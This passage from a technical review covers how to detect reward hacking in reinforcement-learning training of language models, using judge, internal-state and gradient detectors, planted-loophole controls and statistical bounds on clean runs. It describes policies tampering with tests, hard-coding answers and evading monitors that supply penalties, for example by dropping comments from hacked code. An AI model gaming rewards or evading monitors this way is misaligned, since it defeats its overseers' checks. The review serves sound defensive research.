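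The judges were much better at naming mechanical exploits, such as changed tests, than exploits that depend on what the user wanted. They also tended to clear a response when the user had accepted it or the agent had admitted a shortcut. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that, on simpler contest problems, a judging model was highly effective in unambiguous cases and held-out tests added little.

**Internal states.** When a policy writes a token, each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, and a small classifier can learn which vectors accompany hacking. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained such classifiers on Qwen3-8B's attempts at contest coding problems and combined them with simple features of the finished code. The resulting detector scored a hacked attempt above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time, and it added about 8 milliseconds per response.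 The code features alone reached 98.5%, so a tester without access to internal states loses little on this data.

The data came from prompts that openly permitted shortcuts. Without such prompts, only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut. Detectors did worse on unfamiliar exploits, scoring between 0.76 and 0.82 on test tampering when they had not trained on it. In a different coding environment, the internal-state classifier that did best in development fell to 0.634, while another version reached 0.917.

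Jiang and colleagues also show why the labels should include failed attempts, which are as informative for early warning as successful ones. Where the policy could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts, and many rated failed hacks as less suspicious than honest work.

**Gradients.** Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) propose GRIFT in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. To save time, it uses only a small set of added parameters in five layers. It then compresses each gradient into a short vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A person or a strong model reads 16 responses from each cluster and decides which cluster contains the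 hacks.

GRIFT was tested on math and code problems with a disguised copy of the answer in the prompt, and on multiple-choice logic problems that a policy can guess. Its F1 was around 80% on code and logic. A judging model that read the written reasoning scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. Another baseline, also called TRACE, measures how early in its reasoning a policy can give the rewarded answer. It scored about 60% on both.

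GRIFT got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. It would probably do worse when hacks are rare for the same reason. With 1% of responses hacked, the two clusters might separate algebra from geometry instead of isolating the hacks.

| Study | What the detector reads | Best result | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
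| Quan and colleagues | Prompt and response | AUROC 0.962 | Long records of tool use |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Up to ten coding conversations at once | Macro F1 63% | Exploits that depend on the user's intent |
| Jiang and colleagues | Internal states and features of the code | AUC 0.997 within problems | New kinds of exploit and new environments |
| Wang and colleagues | Gradients | F1 about 80% | Runs in which nearly every response is a hack |

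The results come from different data and different scores, so they don't rank the detectors.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that scores well on a benchmark can still produce mostly false alarms during a run, because hacks may be much rarer in the run than in the benchmark. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are hacks, and a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean responses. It would flag 90 hacks and 495 clean responses.

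| | Hacked | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are right. If half the responses were hacks, 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. The test sets are closer to that case, since hacks make up about 20% of Jiang and colleagues' test attempts and 52% of the TRACE conversations. Jiang and colleagues' combined detector caught 99% of hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the other responses. Even so, half of its flags would be wrong if 1% of responses were hacks.

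The flags are still useful for choosing what to read. A reviewer would find about 15 hacks in 100 flagged responses, against 1 in 100 random ones. The number of flags, on the other hand, is a poor measure of how much hacking there is. In principle the tester can correct for false alarms with

hack rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of hacks caught − false-alarm rate)

which gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1% here. But suppose the policy's style changes and the false-alarm rate drifts from 5% to 6% unnoticed. The detector now flags 6.84% of responses, and the formula gives 2.2%, although the real rate is still 1%.

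Reading samples of both flagged and unflagged responses avoids this problem. If 15 of 100 flagged responses are hacks, then about 88 of all 585 flagged responses are. If 300 unflagged responses contain no hacks, the rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 1%, which would add another 94. The overall rate is then between 0.9% and 1.8%, ignoring sampling error in the flagged group. Reading unflagged responses is necessary even when the detector catches most hacks.

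### Detectors that become part of the reward

Developers may want to deduct points from every response their detector flags. This can reduce hacking, but the detector then stops being an independent measure, because training makes flagged responses rarer whether the policy stops hacking or switches to hacks the detector misses.

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 hacks, half of one kind and half of another. The detector catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so it flags 500. After training with the penalty, the policy still produces 1,000 hacks, but 980 of them are now of the second kind. The detector flags 116, so hacking appears to have fallen by 77%.

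Jiang and colleagues saw this happen in GRPO on coding problems, where they used a word-frequency detector as a penalty. The detector's AUC on the policy's own passing responses fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually scored hacks as less suspicious than honest solutions. The policy had largely stopped writing comments in its hacked programs, and 46% of its passing solutions were hacks. An internal-state detector that had not been used in this run still flagged 96% of the hacks.

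Other penalties worked better. When the internal-state detector supplied the penalty, hacks fell from 85.1% to 1.5% of passing solutions on held-out problems, and the share of attempts that were honest and passed hidden tests rose from 5.1% to 18.8%. These figures are credible because a separate judging model, rather than the detector itself, identified the hacks.

Wong and colleagues tried several monitors in their GRPO runs. In runs that ended in hacking despite a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first and last ten steps. There were too few runs to show that the policy was evading the monitors, but it may have done so in one run. The judging model was less accurate on long responses, and in that run the average response grew to more than 1,000 tokens while the model missed hacks.

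A penalty can also fail when the policy doesn't evade the monitor. In another of their runs, a correct answer earned 3 points and correct formatting 0.5, and a monitor that was right 90% of the time removed the 3 points from any response it flagged. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for a correctly formatted wrong answer without a hack, and hacking became more common.

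The Qwen Team's results need the same scrutiny. After training with a penalty from their monitor, the share of attempts that passed the tests and triggered the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, averaged over three benchmarks. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Because the same monitor supplied the penalty and determined which passes counted as clean, we can't tell from these figures whether the policy stopped hacking or found new shortcuts that the monitor misses. However, the researchers reviewed fresh attempts and added new patterns to the monitor, which makes large-scale evasion less likely.

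Developers who use a penalty should keep at least one detector out of training. That detector should work differently from the one used for the penalty, because two judging models may miss the same disguised exploits.

### Planting a loophole

If no measurement shows hacking in a run, the policy may not have hacked, or the measurements may be unable to detect it. To distinguish these cases, the tester can run a positive control by deliberately causing a known kind of hacking and checking whether the measurements detect it.

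The easiest version tests only the reviewers and detectors. Someone slips 20 known hacks into the sample and counts how many the reviewers and detectors find. Finding 18 suggests that they catch about 90% of such hacks, although with only 20 hacks the true figure could be from 70% to 97%. Jiang and colleagues have released all their labelled attempts, and Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, have published some responses and checkpoints from their experiments.

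Checking whether the reward, accuracy and length curves reveal exploitation requires a training run with a known loophole in the reward. With a learned reward model, the tester can create one by adding a bonus for some harmless feature. Suppose correct answers score 2 on average and wrong ones 0, and the modified reward adds 3 points to any response that ends with a particular sentence. As the policy uses that sentence more often, the average reward of wrong answers should rise from 0 towards 3, and the gap between predicted and real accuracy should widen.

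Such a run also shows which measures can miss the loophole. One measure described earlier is how often a correct response outscores a wrong one to the same prompt. It should fall while only some responses contain the sentence and recover once they all do, because the bonus then cancels out. A tester who relied on that measure alone could conclude that the problem had gone away.

A loophole that works on every prompt is easy to detect. Restricting the loophole's bonus to 5% of prompts makes its effect on the overall gap about 20 times smaller, which tests whether the measurements can detect a narrow exploit. A second run without the loophole shows how often false alarms occur.

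Ideally, someone other than the tester chooses the loophole. Anthropic researchers did something similar when they had four teams of human auditors investigate a dialogue model that exploited known biases in reward models and concealed this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a replica for others to practise on.

### Will the policy find the loophole?

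A control is informative only if the policy learns the exploit, and published attempts differ greatly in how easily that happened.

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 LeetCode problems, with a loophole that let a response replace the grading function. The prompt named the function but did not mention the loophole. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps, or 20,000 to 26,000 responses. In tests after training, 79% of responses were hacks, compared with about 0% for a model trained without the loophole. Each run took around three hours on four H200 processors, so this control takes little compute.

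EleutherAI had much more trouble getting slightly larger Qwen 3 models to hack. Its environment has 26 exploit types, and each problem includes a hint from which the model could work out the flaw. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts per problem, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed, so anyone testing with a planted loophole has to read some of the apparent hacks before counting them.

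A likely reason for the difference is that one trick worked on every problem in the LeetCode runs, so each success reinforced the same behavior. With 26 exploits, a success on one problem teaches the policy little that helps on the next. EleutherAI's later model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) fits this explanation. It describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained on documents about how to exploit the environment. When asked to hack, this model did so in 2.1% of responses, compared with 0.9% for the original model, mostly through the same three types of exploit. With GRPO training, it reached near-total exploitation within tens of steps when many of the training problems allowed those three types, but not when few did.

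If the policy never learns the planted exploit, the control is inconclusive. The tester can make the exploit work on more problems, or first fine-tune the policy on examples of it. Khalifa and colleagues used fine-tuning with Countdown-Code, their number puzzle with an editable test. Its main advantage as a control is that a separate program computes the true answer exactly, so the tester can count every response that passes the test without solving the puzzle as a hack, without needing a judging model. In three small models, hacking began earlier when 10% or 20% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were hacks than when 5% were, so the tester has some control over when hacking starts.

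Fine-tuned hacks are a second choice because they may look different from ones that the policy discovers by itself. In either case, developers should discard the policy after the control, because the hacking can spread to other tasks. Hacks made up 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions on HumanEval before fine-tuning and GRPO on Countdown-Code, and 41% afterward. Most of the later hacks hard-coded answers to the visible tests, which differs from the trick planted in training.

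### What a passed control shows

A passed control shows that the measurements can detect that kind of exploit at the rate it reached in the control run. If the alarm went off only when 4% of responses used the planted exploit, a production run without an alarm could still contain the same exploit in 3% of its responses. The report should therefore give the step of the first alarm and the rate of hacking at that step.

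A monitor that catches one exploit may miss another, even in the same environment. In Countdown-Code, after seeing examples of hacking, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without examples, changed the puzzle's target number to match its formula's result. A monitor that watched only the test file would have caught every hack by the 7B model in deterministic sampling and none by the 3B model.

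The gap between reward and accuracy can reveal any exploit that raises the scores of wrong answers, including one that nobody has thought of, provided that enough responses use it and that the independent measure rejects them. A planted closing sentence tests only the first condition, because an answer matcher or a good judge will ignore the sentence. To test the second, the tester can reward something that might also fool the judge, such as a confident claim to have verified the answer. If the judge's accuracy score rises with the reward but a person reading the same responses finds no improvement, the judge can't serve as the independent measure.

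## What a single clean run can and cannot show

Claims in papers that no reward hacking occurred are often based on one long run in which reward and accuracy rose together. Researchers can learn a lot from such a run about the policy it produced, but much less about what would happen if someone trained again.

### CodeScaler's 650-step run

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO to solve contest programming problems, using a learned reward model instead of unit tests. To look for reward hacking, they extended training from their usual 250 steps to 650 and evaluated the policy every 50 steps. The reward model's score and pass@1 both rose steadily, which they describe as confirming "the absence of reward hacking".

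The training problems came from DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 problems with verified tests. The policy wrote eight programs per problem, and the KL coefficient was 0.005. If the batch size of 128 refers to problems rather than programs, the policy wrote about 666,000 programs in 650 steps and trained on each problem three or four times. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score only after 3.7 million responses, more than five times as many.

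Zhu and colleagues don't say which problems the pass@1 curve covers or how many runs they extended. They refer to a single experiment, so they probably extended only one. Their main results use four benchmarks, including 239 problems from CodeContests and 467 from CodeForces, and the curve may show average pass@1 over these. If it covers the training problems instead, it could have risen partly because the policy memorised solutions.

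### What favours the claim

Pass@1 is a strong accuracy measure here because it comes from running the programs, whereas the reward came from a network that scored them without running them. If the policy had mainly learned to write plausible programs that fail, pass@1 would have stalled or dropped while the reward rose.

Zhu and colleagues also blocked two easy exploits in advance. Their software accepts a program only if the response contains exactly one code block and the code is syntactically valid. Any other response gets a reward of 0. A valid program with a raw score of z gets

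ln(1 + e^z)

which is always positive. Even a valid program with a raw score of −3 earns 0.05, so it beats a broken one. The share of invalid responses climbed to at least 30% early in training and then fell to about 7% by step 250. The second exploit is a competent program for the wrong problem. To prevent it, they added examples to the reward model's training data in which the dispreferred program solved a different problem. This lowered the average score of such programs from −6.9 to −14.9.

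The reward model had also been trained on programs like the ones it would score. They came from an earlier 250-step GRPO run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a test-based reward. Zhu and colleagues used programs from the last 150 steps to build 52,574 pairs, each with one passing and one failing program, and fine-tuned SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model, on them. On programs from training records, the fine-tuned model scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time.

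That advantage probably weakens as training continues. The pairs cover only 150 steps of training on tests, but the extended run trained against the reward model for 650 steps. By the end, the policy could have been writing programs unlike any in the pairs.

### What the run leaves open

Rising pass@1 shows that exploitation never grew large enough to cancel the real gains. Milder exploitation could still have occurred alongside those gains, and it would raise the reward model's scores for wrong programs.

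Zhu and colleagues don't plot those scores over time, but their other figures suggest that they rose. At step 0, all programs together averaged 1.73. Correct programs score higher than wrong ones, so the wrong ones must have averaged less than 1.73. In the training records, wrong programs averaged 3.77 and correct ones 10.94. If these figures come from comparable runs, the average score of wrong programs more than doubled. This could happen without exploitation, because many early programs were broken, and a program that fails one test in twenty should score higher than one that doesn't parse. Plotting the scores of wrong programs against the share of tests they pass would help show whether this explains the rise.

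The reward model is also biased toward longer programs, which a policy could exploit. Among the programs it scored highest out of the eight, the wrong ones were 28% longer on average than the correct ones. Harder problems may account for some of this difference. But in one printed pair for the same problem, a correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97 and a wrong one of 661 characters scored 7.53. The paper doesn't include a plot of response length for the extended run, which would have been useful here.

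Other reward models did much worse with the same algorithm and starting model. In an experiment with 44,000 problems, about 20,000 of them synthetic, training with the original SkyworkRM collapsed as responses became extremely long and the reward fell rapidly. Because the reward fell, the collapse looks more like instability than exploitation. With AceCodeRM, the reward model from the *AceCoder* study, performance declined throughout training without a collapse. The clean result therefore applies to one reward model, not to GRPO on code in general.

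In one 650-step run with this reward model, these filters and this KL penalty, any exploitation that occurred didn't stop measured accuracy from rising. That is encouraging, but it is far from confirming that no hacking occurred.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a training set-up leads to hacking in a fraction q of runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

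q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, with no hacked ones | 95% upper bound on the chance that a run hacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A single clean run only loosely bounds how often a set-up hacks. A set-up that hacks in nine runs out of ten still produces a clean first run 10% of the time, which is too often to rule it out at this confidence level.

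A single clean run is some evidence that a set-up rarely leads to hacking. If a set-up leads to hacking in either 80% or 10% of runs, the chance of a clean run is 20% at the first rate and 90% at the second. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before seeing a clean run should afterwards give the 10% rate a probability of 82%.

The formula assumes that the tester notices every hacked run. If the measurements catch only a share s of them, the bound becomes

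q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

Suppose the test detects an exploiting run with probability s. After ten clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that exploit the reward model is 26% if s = 1 and 32% if s = 0.8. After one clean run with s = 0.8, the formula gives 119%, so the result doesn't rule out any exploit rate. Runs with a planted loophole help to estimate s, at least for that kind of exploit.

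Reading responses gives a much tighter bound, but it applies to a single checkpoint rather than to runs in general. If 1,000 randomly chosen responses from one checkpoint contain no hacks, the original formula with n = 1,000 limits that checkpoint's hack rate to 0.3% on similar prompts. A developer deciding whether to deploy that policy needs this figure and can ignore other seeds. But the 1,000 responses provide no information about a second run, whose policy might hack in half its responses. Anyone claiming that a method prevents reward hacking therefore needs the bound over runs.

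### Why checkpoints don't count as runs

Evaluating every 50 steps gives 13 checkpoints by step 650. Treating them as 13 clean runs would wrongly lower the bound from 95% to 21%, because the checkpoints are not independent. Each inherits its parameters from the one before, and all of them share a starting model, a reward model and an order of problems. If the policy happened not to sample an exploit in its first 300 steps, that single chance outcome would explain all six clean checkpoints up to then.

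A standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of checkpoints and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For 13 checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9, it gives 1.1. Testing more often helps to date the start of hacking, but hardly improves the estimate of how many runs would hack.

A clean stretch within a run may also be temporary. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding runs with three phases. The policy first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully. A tester who examined only the middle phase would have found no exploitation.

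### How much runs differ

Many published error bars measure variation across repeated evaluations of one model, not across repeated training runs. The 15-point swings in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* came from evaluating finished models 20 times each. On the 40-problem AMC23, the swings reached 13 points. Moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The study recommends at least ten evaluation seeds for benchmarks this small, which is good advice, but repeated evaluations of one policy don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

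When researchers do repeat the training, average accuracy usually changes little:

- In *SVR* (2026), which trains a model to check and revise its own math answers, three training seeds differed by at most 1.9 points on any benchmark.
- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of code training with three seeds, the standard deviation of pass@1 was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and below 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models after 6,000 steps.
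- Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the same math training three times and estimated a margin of 2 points either way on the pass rate at which it levels off.

By these standards, the one-point difference between PPO and GRPO in *TPPO*, which reports a single seed, could easily be chance.

Stable accuracy across runs doesn't imply that hacking is equally stable. Average accuracy combines small improvements on thousands of problems, so most of the random variation cancels out, but finding a rare exploit can depend on a handful of samples. The hypothetical exploit in the earlier calculation initially appears in one response in 100,000, and 36% of 400-step runs would never sample it.

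The most relevant evidence comes from PPO with learned reward models, although the task was summarising Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with four seeds each, for a million responses per run. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs exploited the reward model. Their rewards were higher, but GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had started leaving out the spaces between words. A team that trained only one seed could easily have seen a clean run.

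Two hacked runs out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The seed also affected the reward models and the starting policies, so PPO's own randomness may not explain the whole difference between runs.

Other failures hardly depend on the seed. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies training on responses from older copies of the policy. At each of four learning rates, all three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same batch, and at four lower rates, none collapsed within 500 steps. Padding may be similarly predictable because a policy can learn it gradually. If so, one clean run is better evidence against padding than against test tampering.

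### When a faulty set-up produces the hacking

A paper can also make the opposite error, reporting hacking that comes largely from bugs in its own setup. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) reported that PPO made models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice.

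Later that year, another group re-examined the code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, which usually removed the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing. After PPO, the policies gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers. The model PPO started from had already answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

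The group first reproduced the reported pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Then it gave the policy and the reward model the full text of the story, switched to a model that could read longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%. The original policy had ended near 50%, the level of guessing.

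The missing text explains only part of the result. When the group removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. The group didn't test whether the new model or the added reasoning stopped the decline. It also didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on the paper's coding task, where it found that a 384-token limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

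Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software, and that companies with less compute than the leading laboratories may still train this way. They said they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They stand by their claim that the experiment illustrates unintended deception.

The critics have the stronger case, because the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. A reward model without access to the evidence can't reliably reward correct answers. The experiment is a fair warning about such reward models, but it provides little evidence about PPO when the reward model has the information it needs.

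To catch these problems before training, testers should count how many prompts exceed the token limit, print the exact input the reward model receives, and confirm that a person could identify the right answer from it. They should also check the starting policy for habits such as always choosing the same letter. If hacking appears and one of these checks fails, they should fix the fault and train again before reporting the hacking.

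### Testing on a limited budget

Few developers can afford 59 long runs. Many of the experiments by Khatri and colleagues took 16,000 GPU-hours each, so 59 of them would take 944,000, more than twice the total for the entire study. Even the re-examination of the story task needed eight A100 processors for about three days per run. But a developer can learn more than one run shows with fewer than 59.

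**Smaller models.** Deng and colleagues' GRPO runs each took about 13 A100-hours with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 49 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Running the smaller model 59 times would take about four days on eight A100s. Deng and colleagues used ten small runs to build a simulator that tracks how likely each prompt is to produce a correct response, a hack or something else. It predicted the larger model's median onset of hacking with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs of that model.

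These experiments used a known loophole that both models could find. A small model may be too weak to discover an exploit that a larger one would use, so hacking in a small run should raise concern more than a clean small run should reduce it.

Ten short stress runs of 400 steps take about as much compute as one run of 4,000 steps, and they give ten separate chances to find an exploit that the starting policy already produces occasionally. But they miss exploits that become likely only late in training. One compromise is to do one full-length run, then continue it several times from a late checkpoint, each time with a different seed and a weaker KL penalty. These continuations share most of their history, so they don't count as independent runs in the formula, but they show whether the clean ending was luck.

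A short run must still train the policy enough to be informative. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used PPO in a small grid world to test a method for preventing reward hacking. It trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. It observed no hacking with a learned reward, but warns that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". Short runs therefore need evidence that accuracy improved, which the CodeScaler run provides.

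If the flaw is in the reward model, three runs that each use a separately trained reward model can reveal more than three runs that use the same one with different seeds. Separately trained reward models are particularly useful for a developer who plans to retrain the reward model later, because a bound from runs with the old model doesn't cover the new one.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) audits judge models before training. It gives each judge strings from 14 families of known exploits, such as gibberish and phrases that open a line of reasoning, and records how often the judge accepts them as correct answers to 471 problems. The audit uses the specific strings that policies produce most often, because their acceptance rates can differ from the family average by up to 67 percentage points.

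The study then fine-tunes starting policies on 2,000 examples that contain all 14 exploits. Each exploit makes up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotate so that three runs cover every exploit at every level. Testers could copy this design to examine many exploits with few runs. But the exploits compete within a run, so one that spreads quickly might keep the others from appearing.

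If 12 teams each complete five clean runs, pooling the 60 runs gives an upper bound on the hacking rate of just under 5%. This works only if the teams' set-ups are similar, which is hard to achieve because the onset of hacking can differ greatly between base models. The teams must also publish hacked runs as readily as clean ones. If teams with hacked runs repair the reward and report only the repaired run, the pooled bound will be too low.

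### Reporting a clean result

The limits belong in the same sentence as the result. With invented figures, such a sentence could read:

We ran PPO once on math problems, for 4,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.02. The gap between predicted and measured accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting value, and accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems rose from 41% to 52%. Reviewers found no hacks in 1,000 random responses from the final policy, which puts the 95% upper bound on its hack rate at 0.3%. We tested no other seeds or reward models.

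For readers to check a statement like this, the paper should disclose:

- the algorithm, starting checkpoint, reward model, KL coefficient and any filters or penalties
- the number of steps, responses per step and passes through the prompts, and the final KL divergence
- the number of runs, what differed between them, and every run that failed or that the researchers stopped early
- which problems each accuracy figure covers, how many there are, and whether the policy trained on them
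- how the researchers judged correctness, and whether that measure shares models or training data with the reward
- complete curves up to the last checkpoint, and the alarm threshold chosen before training
- the average reward of wrong answers and the distribution of response lengths at each checkpoint
- how many responses people read, how the researchers selected them, and what the readers found
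- the results of any planted-loophole run, including the hack rate at the first alarm
- the token limits, the share of prompts and responses that exceeded them, and the exact input to the reward model
- where others can obtain the saved responses and checkpoints to score them again
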